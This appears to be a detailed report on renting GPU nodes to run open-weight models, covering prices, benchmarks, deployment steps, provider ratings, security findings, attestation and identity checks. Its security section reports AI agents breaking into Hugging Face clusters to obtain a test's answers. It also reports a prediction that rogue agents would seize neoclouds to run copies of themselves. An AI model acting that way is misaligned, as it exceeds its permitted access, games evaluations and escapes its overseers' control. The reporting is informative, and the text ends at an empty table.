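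Smaller customers faced a shortage mainly because they were competing with AI companies willing to sign very long contracts. 凤凰网's *英伟达顶尖GPU价格首次“环比下跌”，需求崩了吗？* (2026) reports SemiAnalysis' later finding that the market for rentals under three years was almost frozen for most of 2026. Nearly all new capacity had gone into contracts of up to five years. Providers like these contracts because they can borrow against the guaranteed income, and one large customer takes less sales work than dozens of small ones.

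Availability had improved by November but was still patchy. In Sarı's snapshot of 5 November, providers confirmed stock for 30% of H100 listings, 15% of B200 listings and 10% of B300 listings. These percentages count catalogue entries rather than GPUs, and the totals include listings whose status was unknown. A renter looking for the B300 node that Kimi K3 needs would have had to try several providers.

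### The November price cuts

Prices for the newest chips began to fall in the autumn. According to Parekh, Ornn's B300 price dropped 24% between mid-October and late November, while the H200 fell 16% and the B200 about 9% from their peaks in early November. EconoTimes' H200 figure, by contrast, rose 14.7% in a week. This could be a partial recovery after a larger fall, or the two sources could be using different indices.

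SpaceX, which rents out GPUs from its own data centres, made one of the largest price cuts. The report in 钛媒体 says it cut the price of small clusters of Blackwell chips, the generation that includes the B200 and B300, from about $15–15.50 per GPU-hour to $10–12, or from about $120–124 an hour to $80–96 for eight GPUs. The new price was close to what large customers such as Anthropic and Google were already paying. SpaceX also began offering about 50,000 H200s that Anthropic had decided not to keep, at around $5 per GPU-hour from early 2027, or about $40 an hour for eight. However, a "small cluster" at SpaceX may still be much bigger than one node.

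凤凰网 reports that SemiAnalysis found a 10% fall in contract prices for the B300 and the related GB300 in November, the first monthly fall on record for most contracts. SemiAnalysis attributed the fall to new supply rather than weaker demand. An Nvidia programme was bringing more than 600 megawatts of capacity to market, mostly for contracts of one to three years. New US export rules had also freed about 300 megawatts that overseas customers had been renting. SemiAnalysis equates 50 megawatts with about 24,000 GB300s, so those 300 megawatts could power roughly 144,000 of them. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* also describes a "sudden overhang of supply" in recent weeks.

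Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, said that rents were falling for deployments of about 5,000 GPUs or fewer but rising for large clusters with fast connections, according to EconoTimes' *Musk Says SpaceX’s Average GPU Rental Price Rises* (2026). A single node is at the very small end of that range. Musk has an interest in how customers see the market, since SpaceX rents out GPUs and is looking for more to rent, but his claim is consistent with the company's own price cuts.

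People who rent by the hour may have to wait for the full benefit of new capacity. Buyers could already book as many as 20,000 GB300s for February 2027, but most of the new capacity is for leases of a year or more. SemiAnalysis describes much of the short-term market as capacity left over from longer contracts. If providers can't find enough customers for those contracts, more of their nodes should become available on demand.

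## What benchmarks show about speed and cost per token on a node

A node's cost per token is its hourly rent divided by the number of tokens it processes in an hour, which depends heavily on how many people use it at once. With 17 or 18 simultaneous users, eight H200s can generate about 3.1 million tokens of DeepSeek R1 output an hour, at 50 tokens per second for each user. A single user at the same speed gets 180,000 tokens an hour for the same rent.

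### How InferenceX measures speed

The most detailed public results come from InferenceX, an open-source benchmark suite that SemiAnalysis runs on real GPUs and repeats as serving software improves. In its standard chat test, each request has about 8,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output. SemiAnalysis' *Running DeepSeek R1 on H200* explains that the test varies the number of simultaneous requests and measures two speeds. Interactivity is the number of tokens per second that each user receives once an answer has started. Throughput is the number of tokens per second that each GPU processes across all users.

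Throughput in this test includes input tokens, which make up eight ninths of the total, so a GPU with a throughput of 900 tokens per second generates about 100 new tokens per second. Input tokens are cheaper because the model can process a whole prompt in parallel, while it usually generates an answer one token at a time.

Serving more users at once raises throughput but slows each user's output, so SemiAnalysis compares chips at the same interactivity, measured in tokens per second per user. R1 on the H200 peaks at 2,965 tokens per second per GPU, but drops to 982 when each user receives 50 tokens per second.

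### DeepSeek R1 on five chips

The table shows throughput for R1 at 50 tokens per second per user.

| GPU | Total tokens per second per GPU | Weight format | Newest run (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 74 | FP8 | 13 February |
| MI300X | 240 | FP8 | 18 May |
| H200 | 982 | FP8 | 20 May |
| B300 | 1,779 | FP8 | 25 July |
| B200 | 4,610 | FP4 | 6 August |

The B200 result in SemiAnalysis' *Running DeepSeek R1 on B200* uses weights compressed to FP4, while the B300 result in SemiAnalysis' *Running DeepSeek R1 on B300* uses FP8. This difference explains why the B200 looks 2.6 times as fast as the newer B300. SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles* include a test of both formats on the B200 with GLM-5, another large open-weight model. At 50 tokens per second per user, the FP8 copy cost about 2.7 times as much per token as the FP4 copy. If R1 gains as much from FP4, a B200 running it in FP8 would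 process about 1,700 tokens per second, close to the B300's speed.

The H100's result is about one thirteenth of the H200's, although the two chips do arithmetic equally fast and the H200's memory is only 43% faster. SemiAnalysis' *Running DeepSeek R1 on H100* doesn't explain the gap, but the most likely cause is the network. R1 needs at least two H100 nodes, and the slow links between them matter most when each user needs tokens quickly. With no minimum speed per user, the H100s reached 1,376 tokens per second per GPU.

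All the H100 runs also date from a single week in February, and they used Dynamo, Nvidia's software for serving a model across several machines. Some runs used one group of GPUs to process prompts and another to generate answers. Each group needs its own copy of the model, so running R1 this way takes at least four H100 nodes.

SemiAnalysis also ran multi-node tests on the H200, B200 and B300, but the table's results for these chips probably came from single nodes, because they used plain SGLang without Dynamo. SemiAnalysis' *Running DeepSeek R1 on MI300X* lists only plain SGLang. It covers 15 configurations, compared with 161 for the H200, so the MI300X may have more room for improvement.

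### From speed to cost

The cost per token follows from the rent and the throughput:

cost per million tokens = (rent per GPU-hour × 1,000,000) ÷ (tokens per second per GPU × 3,600 × share of capacity used)

The share of capacity used is 1 if the node is fully loaded for the whole rental. If it does half as much work, the share is 0.5 and each token costs twice as much.

SemiAnalysis calculates a cost of $0.34 per million tokens for R1 on the H200, assuming $1.22 per GPU-hour and full load. Renters can't get that hourly rate, which is an estimate of what a hyperscaler pays to own and run the chip. Even SemiAnalysis' "retail" rate of $2.05 is less than half of November's median advertised rent of $4.61. At the same speed, a million tokens would cost about $0.99 at $3.49 per GPU-hour, which is between the H200's spring and November rents. They would cost $1.30 at the November median and $1.95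 at the late-November price of $6.88.

At the November medians, R1 costs $1.46 per million tokens on the B300, $3.38 on the MI300X and $14.68 on the H100. The H200 is therefore the cheapest of the four FP8 options, although the B300 is faster. The MI300X's rent is low for the amount of memory it has, but its low speed more than cancels out that advantage. Even at 30 tokens per second per user, where it does much better, a million tokens cost $1.29, compared with $0.92 on the H200.

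### One person on a whole node

Eight H200s cost $27.92 an hour at $3.49 per GPU-hour. One person continuously receiving 50 tokens per second gets 180,000 tokens an hour, at a cost of about $155 per million output tokens. At the November median price, the cost would be $205 per million.

The $155 counts only output tokens, while the $0.99 above counts input tokens as well. Charging the fully loaded node's whole rent to output turns the $0.99 into $8.88 per million output tokens. One person using the node alone therefore pays about 17.5 times as much per output token. The loaded node serves roughly that many users, since its eight GPUs together generate about 873 tokens per second and each user receives 50.

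At Moonshot AI's launch prices for Kimi K3, a much larger model than R1, one million output tokens and eight million input tokens cost $39 in total. Someone running R1 on a rented node with no other users pays about four times that.

In practice, a single user can get more than 50 tokens per second. The H200 tests include results at 100 tokens per second, which would halve the cost to $78 per million output tokens. But few people keep a model generating text all the time. If it generates text for six minutes of each hour at 50 tokens per second, the cost rises to about $1,550 per million output tokens.

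### Why batching makes tokens cheaper

A single user leaves most of the node's capacity idle. To write one token, the eight GPUs must read R1's 37 billion active parameters, or about 37 GB, from memory. With a combined memory bandwidth of 38.4 terabytes per second, they could do this about 1,000 times a second. Real speeds are far lower because, according to SemiAnalysis, GPUs spend much of their time starting and synchronising thousands of small programs.

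Batching uses this idle capacity. The serving software runs the next token of many conversations through the model together, so many of the delays occur once per batch instead of once per user. Tokens routed to the same expert also share one read of its weights.

In an MoE model, this sharing is limited in small batches. R1 sends each token to 8 of the 256 routed experts in a layer. If 18 users' tokens go to experts at random, they need about 111 different experts per layer, compared with 144 if there were no overlap. The GPUs then read about 300 GB per step, which takes about 8 milliseconds at full memory speed. That is fast enough for 50 tokens per second per user, which allows 20 milliseconds per step. Most of the saving at this batch size comes from using idle capacity, and sharing expert weights matters more in larger batches.

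SemiAnalysis's May 2026 tests of Kimi K2.5 and K2.6 show the trade-off between speed and cost per token on a single node of eight H200s. The tests used vLLM and Moonshot AI's released 4-bit weights, without further quantization. The last column uses November's median rent of $4.61 per GPU-hour.

| Simultaneous requests | Tokens per second per user | Total tokens per second per GPU | Cost per million total tokens |
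|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 91 | 384 | $3.33 |
| 8 | 70 | 590 | $2.17 |
| 16 | 47 | 798 | $1.60 |
| 32 | 29 | 991 | $1.29 |
| 64 | 17 | 1,175 | $1.09 |

Going from 4 to 64 simultaneous requests cuts the cost per token by two thirds, but each user receives tokens at less than a fifth of the speed. The benefit shrinks as the batch grows. Doubling from 4 to 8 requests raises throughput by 54%, while doubling from 32 to 64 raises it by 19%.

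Users of a busy node also wait longer for an answer to start. *InferenceX, explained*, a guide to the results by the software vendor Morph, lists a wait of 0.35 seconds for a single DeepSeek V4 Pro request on B300s and 4.25 seconds with 64 simultaneous requests on B200s. Some of that difference may come from the chips.

### DeepSeek V4 Pro

SemiAnalysis' *Running DeepSeek V4 Pro on B200* reports that each B200 GPU running V4 Pro processes 1,599 tokens per second when each user gets 50 tokens per second, and 2,178 when each user gets 30. At November's median rent of $7.99 per GPU-hour, this costs $1.39 and $1.02 per million total tokens, respectively. SemiAnalysis labels these results FP4, but that doesn't necessarily mean the model was compressed beyond its released form, because DeepSeek released V4 Pro's experts in 4 bits. In its first tests of the model, SemiAnalysis used the released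 weights on most chips.

Throughput per GPU normally falls as the speed per user rises, but SemiAnalysis lists higher throughput at 75 tokens per second per user (2,742 tokens per second per GPU) than at 50. The result at 75 used Dynamo, probably on more than one node, so the vLLM results are a better guide for someone renting a single node.

SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 1.6T — H200 vs MI300X* tests the H200 with 1,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens. Throughput is lower than in the standard test because half the tokens are output.

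| Tokens per second per user | H200: tokens per second per GPU | H200: cost at $4.61 | MI300X: tokens per second per GPU | MI300X: cost at $2.92 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | 370 | $3.46 | 263 | $3.08 |
| 19 | 344 | $3.72 | 130 | $6.24 |
| 26 | 311 | $4.12 | 81 | $10.01 |

The costs are per million total tokens at November's median rents. SemiAnalysis labels both sets of results FP8, but the H200 results probably come from the released weights with 4-bit experts, because the throughput and number of simultaneous users match a single eight-GPU node, which couldn't hold a full FP8 copy.

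The MI300X results show that V4 Pro can run on that chip, although SGLang's documentation lists only the smaller V4 Flash for it. At these rents, the MI300X is slightly cheaper than the H200 at 13 tokens per second per user, but it soon becomes much more expensive as speed increases.

### Coding agents and Kimi K3

SemiAnalysis' newest results come from AgentX, a test that replays recorded coding-agent sessions. Throughput in this test can look very high. *Running DeepSeek V4 Pro on B300*, from SemiAnalysis, reports 71,955 tokens per second per GPU at 50 tokens per second per user, about 45 times the B200's result in the chat test.

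Most of these tokens require very little computation. The median AgentX turn has 142,000 input tokens and 444 output tokens, and nearly all of the input repeats earlier parts of the session. The server reads most of each request from its cache instead of recomputing it, but the throughput still includes those tokens, as SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 1.6T — H200 vs MI325X* explains. At the median lengths, a GPU that processes 71,955 tokens per second generates only about 225 new tokens per second. AgentX costs per token are therefore not comparable with those from the chat test.

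AgentX is still useful for comparing chips on long sessions. According to SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 1.6T — B200 vs H200*, V4 Pro reaches 5,534 tokens per second per GPU on the H200 at 87 tokens per second per user, and 43,743 per GPU on the B200 at 91 per user. This gap is much wider than the difference in rent. Part of the reason is probably that the weights leave more room for cache on a B200 node. The two results also use different number formats, and the B200 run may have used more than one node.

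In the AgentX results Morph lists for Kimi K3 on the B300, each GPU processes 6,083 tokens per second when each user gets 50 tokens per second, and 4,051 when each user gets 100. With November's median rent and 50 tokens per second per user, a million total tokens cost about $0.43. A single user gets 220 tokens per second after a 1.69-second wait, so an agent working alone runs quickly but leaves much of an expensive node idle.

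K3's cache limits how many agents can share that node. SemiAnalysis found that eight B300s have room for 3.25 million tokens of cache after loading the weights. Throughput stopped rising at about eight simultaneous requests. Beyond that, sessions pushed each other's data out of the cache, so the GPUs had to process long prompts again. The share of input that came from the cache fell below 10%, although 95% was theoretically possible. One B300 node therefore suits a small team of coding agents.

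At launch, renters running K3 on two B200 nodes couldn't use speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts several tokens and the main model checks them all at once. K3's drafting model didn't work when the main model was split between nodes by layer.

### Why a first-time renter may get less

Lambda tested V4 Pro on one node of eight B200s with a standard release of vLLM and 32 simultaneous requests. The node processed 4,561 total tokens per second, or 570 per GPU, and each user received 28.5 tokens per second. InferenceX lists 2,178 total tokens per second per GPU at a similar speed per user, nearly four times as much. At the same rent, a million total tokens cost $3.89 on Lambda's setup and $1.02 at the InferenceX rate.

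Part of the gap comes from the workload, since Lambda's requests had twice as much output for the same input. Counting only output, SemiAnalysis' tuned setup still generated about 242 tokens per second per GPU, roughly twice the 114 from Lambda's node, even though Lambda's setup is one that a cloud company recommends to customers. SemiAnalysis picks the best result at each speed from 154 configurations of V4 Pro on the B200, whereas a first-time renter may try only one.

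The fastest results can also depend on special software. SemiAnalysis tested V4 Pro on AMD's MI355X with a separate development version of SGLang, and warned in May 2026 that the main version would be about ten times slower. *DeepSeekV4 1.6T Day 0 to Day 43 Performance Over Time* (Shan, Quilici and Chen, 2026) reports a hundredfold gain for the development version within 26 days of the model's release. On the B200, which worked well from the start, throughput rose by about 70% in roughly six weeks.

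An early test of DeepSeek V3 shows this progress over a longer period. *DeepSeek V3 LLM NVIDIA H200 GPU Inference Benchmarking*, by Dominguez, reports a test on eight H200s for the cloud company Verda, using a version of SGLang not yet tuned for the chip. At the lightest load, the node generated 773 tokens per second and each user received about 7. In the 2026 tests, R1, which has the same architecture, generated slightly more per node while giving each user 50 tokens per second, with prompts eight times as long, so the early figures don't indicate what a renter would get now.

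With speculative decoding, speed also depends on the text. Answers arrive much faster if the main model accepts most of the drafted tokens, but it may accept fewer for an unusual task. Lambda's test used random text, and the model accepted only about a third of the drafts. A renter with ordinary prompts could get a higher acceptance rate.

Speed tests don't necessarily show whether a model's answers are good. For more than a week after V4 Pro's release, Nvidia's TensorRT-LLM software could run the model without crashing but produce invalid text, because one component was built for a smaller internal vector size than V4 Pro's. SemiAnalysis found the fault and wrote a fix. A renter who uses new software should check some answers as well as the speed.

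InferenceX measures a server already running under steady load, but a renter also pays for setup and quiet periods. If someone rents eight H200s for eight hours, spends the first two hours getting R1 to work, and runs the node at half capacity for the other six, they use 37.5% of the capacity they rented. At November's median rent, that raises the cost from $1.30 to about $3.48 per million total tokens.

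## What deployment guides and user reports show about running the model on a rented node

Running DeepSeek V3 on a rented node of eight H200s requires three installation commands, a download of about 690 GB and one command to start the server. This can take less than an hour if the machine works properly and the connection is fast. People who test GPU clouds report that faults in a provider's machines or networks can cause long delays.

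### From an empty machine to a working model

A renter needs to check the disk size before starting the node. DeepSeek V3's files are slightly larger than the 671 GB of the main model, mostly because they include an extra module for drafting tokens. The operating system and serving software also need space, so 1 TB is a sensible minimum. The default disk may be much smaller, and some platforms don't let customers enlarge it later.

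Renters are charged from the moment the machine starts, so a slow download adds to the cost. The table uses November's median rents and assumes the connection runs at full speed throughout the download.

| Model and node | Download | At 10 gigabits per second | At 1 gigabit per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 on 8×H200 | 690 GB | 9 minutes, $6 | 92 minutes, $57 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro on 8×H200 | 893 GB | 12 minutes, $7 | 119 minutes, $73 |
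| Kimi K3 on 8×B300 | 1,561 GB | 21 minutes, $26 | 208 minutes, $259 |

Real downloads are often slower, because other customers may share the connection. If a provider offers network storage, a renter can download the weights to it using a cheap machine without GPUs, then attach the storage to the GPU node.

The three installation commands in vLLM's recipe create a separate Python environment, switch to it, and install vLLM with a suitable build of PyTorch, the library that handles the model's arithmetic. One longer command then starts the server.

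| Part of the command | What it does |
|---|---|
| `vllm serve` | Starts a server that accepts requests over the network |
| `deepseek-ai/DeepSeek-V3` | Names the model on Hugging Face; vLLM downloads it if it isn't on the disk |
| `--trust-remote-code` | Lets Python code supplied with the model's files run on the machine |
| `--tensor-parallel-size 8` | Divides the model's large matrices among eight GPUs |
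| `--enable-expert-parallel` | Gives each GPU 32 whole experts per layer instead of a slice of all 256 |
| `--enable-auto-tool-choice` | Lets the model choose when to call a tool, such as a search function |
| `--tool-call-parser deepseek_v3` | Turns the text of a tool call into a form that other software can use |
| `--chat-template` and a file name | Sets how vLLM combines messages and tool descriptions into one prompt |
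| `--reasoning-parser deepseek_v3` | Separates any written-out reasoning from the final answer |

vLLM also gives a shorter version that stops after the expert setting, which is enough for ordinary chat. The template file in the longer version is part of vLLM's source code, so someone who installed only the packaged program may have to download it separately. The option to trust remote code carries little risk with DeepSeek's own files. With a modified copy from an unknown uploader, it lets a stranger's code run on the node.

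The server then copies the weights from the disk into GPU memory. This takes a little over two minutes if the disk reads 5 GB a second, and 23 minutes at 0.5 GB a second. vLLM's configuration for newer AMD nodes allows 30 minutes for this step, so the launch would fail if the disk averaged less than about 0.4 GB a second. After the copy, the software needs a few minutes to prepare its GPU programs.

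The simplest test is to ask the model a question with a known answer. vLLM also supplies a speed test that sends 16 requests almost at once, each with 8,000 random input tokens, and has the model write 1,000 tokens in response to each. InferenceX's chat test used the same lengths, and an H200 node gave each of 17 or 18 users about 50 tokens a second. A much lower speed suggests a fault or poor settings.

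The published command sets no access key. If the server's port is open to the internet, anyone who finds it can use the model at the renter's expense. The renter can add a key or connect through SSH, an encrypted connection to the machine.

Rental charges continue after the renter stops vLLM or closes their laptop. The renter has to copy any results elsewhere and then shut down the machine through the provider's website. Many providers keep charging for the disk until the renter deletes it. On a marketplace, someone else may rent the GPUs in the meantime, leaving the saved weights on a machine the renter can't restart.

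### The bill for an eight-hour session

The example below assumes one hour of set-up, four hours of use and three idle hours while the renter reads results or fixes code. It also assumes 1 TB of storage at $0.10 per GB per month. It uses two rents, the median advertised rate and the higher late-November price.

| Item | At $36.88 an hour | At $55.04 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Set-up, 1 hour | $36.88 | $55.04 |
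| Use, 4 hours | $147.52 | $220.16 |
| Idle time, 3 hours | $110.64 | $165.12 |
| Storage, 8 hours | $1.10 | $1.10 |
| Total | $296.14 | $441.42 |

Each hour of actual use therefore costs $74 to $110, twice the advertised rent. With a 1-gigabit connection, the download takes 83 minutes longer and adds $51 to $76 to the bill. These figures exclude tax and the data-transfer fees that some hosts charge.

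Leaving the same node on for a 730-hour month costs about $27,000 to $40,300. Using it for eight hours a day on 20 working days, and shutting it down each evening, costs about $6,000 to $8,900, including a month of storage. Leaving it on by mistake from Friday at 6 pm to Monday at 9 am costs $2,300 to $3,500.

Keeping the 1 TB disk between sessions costs about $100 a month at the assumed price, as much as 18 downloads of DeepSeek V3 at 10 gigabits a second but less than two at 1 gigabit. Storage is therefore worth paying for mainly when the connection is slow.

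### How much skill it takes

Someone who can use a Linux command line can follow these steps when everything works. Some of the best first-hand accounts of what goes wrong come from SemiAnalysis, whose staff rent machines from GPU clouds for its ClusterMAX ratings.

Nanos, Nishball and Patel report in *Vast.ai* that they rented a machine in Czechia through that marketplace during the 2025 round of testing. The machine worked, but they had to set up SSH access by hand and found reliability and performance unpredictable. They also had trouble opening an account on Clore, a smaller marketplace whose hosts are hobbyists and small cryptocurrency miners.

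Larger providers had problems too, including Crusoe, where SemiAnalysis repeatedly ran into errors caused by mismatched versions of Nvidia's driver software inside containers. Such an error can stop a model from using the GPUs, and a customer who controls only the container can't replace the driver on the host machine. At Fluidstack, by contrast, SemiAnalysis had usable clusters within hours of the handover, and the company's engineers took hours to fix problems that might take a hyperscaler weeks.

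Renters who need two nodes for Kimi K3 also depend on the network between them. *Most Neoclouds Suck At Security* (Nanos, Harshe and Bhatt, 2026) describes a cluster where the testers could see 80 nodes on the network, but a basic connection test between their own four nodes failed. The provider had to correct its settings before they could continue.

These testers are specialists, so a beginner might take longer to recognise the same faults. But they mostly test clusters of several machines, which have more parts that can fail than a single node.

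Coding agents can now do much of the setup. vLLM provides the command for every configuration as plain text, which an agent can read. Nanos and colleagues used a coding agent to build a working attack between two customer accounts in an afternoon, which is harder than starting a server from a published recipe. This is only indirect evidence about ordinary deployments, and experts were directing the agent. An agent with access to the node can read an error, change a setting and try again. It can't repair the provider's network, and the renter still has to choose the machine, pay for it and make sure it gets shut down.

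### How ClusterMAX 3.0 tested providers

*ClusterMAX 3.0* (Nanos, Harshe and Kruse, 2026), published in September 2026, gives the latest ratings and covers 77 of the 323 providers that SemiAnalysis tracks. The firm did extensive tests at only 25 providers, on 32 clusters, between April and July. It tested others lightly or analysed their business.

The full test has three phases. The first is an audit that takes a few minutes and compares the installed software with the oldest versions that have no known security holes. Performance tests then take a few hours, and reliability tests, which include simulated hardware failures, take several days. Both need at least four nodes. SemiAnalysis has also interviewed more than 200 customers and rates providers on ten criteria, including security, networking, reliability and price.

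SemiAnalysis gave medals to only 19 providers. CoreWeave and Nebius received Platinum, the top tier, and Google Cloud and Oracle received Gold. Lambda stayed at Silver, while Azure fell to Silver and Crusoe to Bronze. Another 15 providers received a "Participation Ribbon" for doing the bare minimum. Vast.ai and RunPod both had Bronze ratings in the previous rounds, according to SemiAnalysis' *GPU Cloud Reviews*, but the firm has since raised its standards.

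Nebius earned its promotion partly through a reliability test. Scott (2026) reports in *Reliability Tests Crown CoreWeave* that SemiAnalysis deliberately caused a fault in one of the company's Nvidia racks. Nebius' system detected it at once and restored the affected server in 8 hours and 40 minutes without human help. Other racks of the same type needed manual work.

That is a good result for a company with a long contract, but the repair took longer than the whole session in the bill above. Someone renting by the hour would do better to start another node, if one is available, and download the weights again.

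The ratings are a rough guide for someone renting a single node because they cover managed clusters, where the provider also runs the software that connects the machines and schedules jobs. Scott also notes that SemiAnalysis' founder, Dylan Patel, has a personal investment in Fluidstack, which the new ratings list as "Unavailable".

### What the security tests found

SemiAnalysis' security testers looked for known software flaws, some more than three years old, and for mistakes in how providers had set up their systems. They found no new types of vulnerability, but Nanos and colleagues report that the known flaws and setup mistakes let them see information about other customers at several providers and, in one case, run code in another customer's account. The testers demonstrated that attack between two accounts of their own.

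In that case, customers shared the control software for a cluster managed by Kubernetes, a common system for running containers on many machines. The cluster's software was more than two years out of date, and the control program on each machine was reachable from the internet. Another customer sold access to open models by the token, and an attacker could have read its users' prompts and perhaps changed the answers.

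Another provider gave each customer a page of charts about their own machines, but the page used an access key that could retrieve every customer's data. The customers included banks, telecoms companies and a national intelligence agency. On a third provider's internal network, the testers could list 532 machines and connections, some belonging to other customers.

A customer who rents all eight GPUs usually has the server to themselves, which removes some of these risks. But customers may still share networks, storage and monitoring systems, and a previous customer may have tampered with the machine. Many servers have an Nvidia BlueField network card, which contains a small computer with its own operating system. If the provider leaves the card in its default mode, a customer with full control of the server can replace that operating system, and erasing the server's disks doesn't undo the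 change. The testers checked only a handful of providers and found an open path to the card on at least one machine.

The research firm Omdia studied 50 neoclouds and found that 43% were looking for network engineers and security specialists, according to BizTechReports (2026). Like the evidence from SemiAnalysis, this suggests a shortage of security staff.

On 1 September, two days after SemiAnalysis published its security findings, Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and Safe Superintelligence, wrote that "Neoclouds have limited cybersecurity." In the post, which Nanos and colleagues reproduce, he predicted that the next AI agents to go rogue would try to take over a neocloud and run more copies of themselves. He urged neoclouds to strengthen their security and urged companies with strong cybersecurity models to help them.

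"Next time" in his post probably refers to a July 2026 incident in which AI agents at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face's systems and gained administrator control of several clusters, apparently to find the answers to a test. This makes an attack on a neocloud plausible, although an agent would also need its own weights, which are public only if it is based on an open-weight model.

The providers' known replies are to SemiAnalysis' findings, not to Sutskever's post. Some providers ignored the firm's reports, answered slowly or became confrontational, and SemiAnalysis then told some of their customers and investors. One provider blamed a missing network key on its rush to hand over an unfinished cluster. Another's marketing team twice asked SemiAnalysis to remove or soften a finding from 2025, saying its engineers had since fixed the problem. SemiAnalysis kept the finding but corrected its date.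 Within 90 days, and by the time of publication, every provider had either confirmed a fix in writing or passed a check by the testers.

### What a renter has to trust a marketplace host with

On a marketplace, the renter often doesn't know who owns the machine. Nanos, Nishball and Patel found that Vast.ai shows a data centre's identification number and country, but not the company that runs it. Vast.ai has a "secure cloud" filter and says many of its data-centre partners hold a recognised security certification. These give some assurance about procedures, but the renter still can't look up the host's record by name.

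According to *Section C · Economics & operations*, a personal guide to Vast.ai, the platform is responsible for removing dishonest hosts and settling disputes, hosts for updating and monitoring their machines, and renters for protecting their own data. The guide recommends the secure tier for sensitive work, although it has fewer machines and higher prices.

A renter can't tell from inside a container whether the host is reading its files and memory, which can hold passwords, prompts and answers. Encrypting the disk gives little protection while the model is running, because the key is in memory too. DeepSeek V3's weights are public, so a host gains nothing by copying them, but a company's own fine-tuned version could be worth stealing.

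Some data-centre GPUs offer confidential computing, which encrypts data in use and lets the chip prove its identity with a key from Nvidia. This proof is called attestation, and customers can't access it on many rented GPUs.

### Identifying a rented GPU by its timing

Without attestation, a renter can still check some of a host's claims by measuring the GPU. In *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026), Alpay and Alpay tested a way to do this on five rented GPUs: a V100, an H200, a B200, an RTX 5090 and an RTX PRO 6000. The method requires only running an ordinary program.

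A GPU contains many small processors, and each one reaches some parts of memory faster than others. The program makes one processor at a time perform a chain of memory reads, each of which must finish before the next can start. The resulting table of delays serves as a fingerprint, which the program condenses into a small file that someone else can check without a GPU.

Alpay and Alpay tested whether the fingerprint was stable by running the RTX 5090 at full load for six hours and measuring its delays about once a minute. The delays typically varied by 0.09 clock cycles, or 0.025% of the average. A simple classifier then used the pattern of delays alone to match all 358 processors to the correct GPU, either the RTX 5090 or the RTX PRO 6000.

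This comparison is fairly easy because the two products have different numbers of processors and amounts of cache. Alpay and Alpay rely on earlier research for the harder claim that timing can distinguish two GPUs of the same model. It would be better to test whether timing can detect a host replacing one H200 with another.

The method also uses patterns specific to each type of chip. The V100's memory behaved as a single area. The H200's processors formed two groups of 66, and reads from one side to the other took 31 cycles longer. The B200's formed two groups of 74, matching the two pieces of silicon in the chip, with a 30-cycle delay between them. A host that supplied a V100 in place of an H200 would therefore fail the check. An H100 might pass as an H200, since the two use the same processor design and the study didn't include an H100. A renter running DeepSeek V3 would notice that substitution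 anyway, because the weights don't fit on eight H100s.

Network delays show roughly where a GPU is. Data in optical fibre travel at about two thirds of the speed of light, so a reply with a round trip of 0.79 milliseconds can't have come from more than about 79 kilometres away. Alpay and Alpay measured delays to the B200 from 169 devices in known places and discarded one impossible result. The remaining measurements placed the GPU within 44 kilometres of the data centre the provider had named and ruled out all 11 false locations. An earlier test with 30 measuring points ruled out only nine of 11.

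A host can delay its replies to make the machine seem farther away, but it can't make them arrive faster than the signal travels. The host can also refuse to run the program. Someone renting a full node would have to test all eight GPUs, and even eight correct results wouldn't show whether the host was reading the prompts.

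## What providers' documents say about verifying a customer's identity

Vast.ai, RunPod and Lambda all let people sign up online and rent servers with eight GPUs. None lists a government ID among the standard steps for new renters. All three check that the customer can pay, and Vast.ai and RunPod also require a confirmed email address. Some providers ask for identity documents in particular cases, such as after suspicious account activity or before a first cryptocurrency payment.

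### Three meanings of "verified"

Providers use the word "verify" for checks that establish different things. In the simplest check, the provider emails a link and the customer clicks it, which shows that someone can read messages sent to that address but not who that person is.

Providers also confirm that a payment method works. Lambda makes a $10 pre-authorisation charge to a new card and refunds it within a few days, according to its *Managing billing*. Genesis Cloud, a GPU provider, places a $1 hold for seven days, according to Panchal's *Payment Method Requirements for Genesis Cloud Services*. A successful charge shows that the card exists and its issuer will accept a small payment. It is weak evidence that the customer can pay a large bill, since $10 covers less than ten minutes on eight B200s at November's median rent.

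A provider needs evidence from outside the account to confirm who a person is. Usually the customer uploads a government identity document, and the provider or a specialist company checks that it is genuine and belongs to the customer. For a business, the check covers its registration and who controls it. Companies call these know-your-customer (KYC) checks.

Some providers treat the last two checks as interchangeable. The server company Latitude.sh validates a new account if the customer uploads a government ID or buys $100 of credit. The cloud company Vultr writes that a valid payment method "verifies your identity", and DigitalOcean's *Payment Methods*, last edited in March 2026, makes a similar claim about payment information.

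### What a payment record can establish

A card payment links an account to a cardholder, whom the card issuer has usually identified under banking rules. Investigators with the right legal powers can ask the issuer for the cardholder's name and address. The cloud company normally can't see the issuer's records. It knows the billing details the customer entered and whether the issuer approved the charge.

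Some providers get stronger evidence from 3D Secure, which has the card issuer ask the customer for a password or one-time code. Alibaba Cloud notes that some places, including the European Union, legally require this step when a customer adds a card. Genesis Cloud accepts only cards that support it. The step makes it more likely that the cardholder agreed to the purchase, but the provider still relies on the issuer to know who the cardholder is.

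Even a perfect payment record identifies only who pays, who may not be the person using the GPUs. A university's card might cover dozens of students. Nebius's service agreement (2026) holds the customer responsible for everything that happens under the account, whether or not the customer authorised it, and requires the customer to authenticate its own users. Nebius therefore knows who is liable but may not know who ran a particular command.

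The most useful records may also belong to another company. Vast.ai's *Billing* says that card numbers go directly to the payment processor Stripe and that Vast.ai never sees or stores them, but its *Privacy Policy* (2025) lists card numbers among the financial information it may collect. The policy is written in general terms, so the billing page probably describes what happens more accurately. Someone tracing a payment might therefore need records from Vast.ai, Stripe and the card issuer.

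For these reasons, a payment record is more useful for investigating a customer afterwards than for deciding whether to rent to them. The provider also can't learn from it what the customer plans to do with the machine.

### What five providers require

The table adds Nebius, a neocloud whose customers accept a service agreement and an order form, and Google Cloud, a hyperscaler. "Not stated" means the sign-up, billing and policy documents discussed in this section don't mention a requirement, though the provider may still have one. The dates are those of the documents, and many help pages are undated.

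| Requirement | Vast.ai | RunPod | Lambda | Nebius | Google Cloud |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
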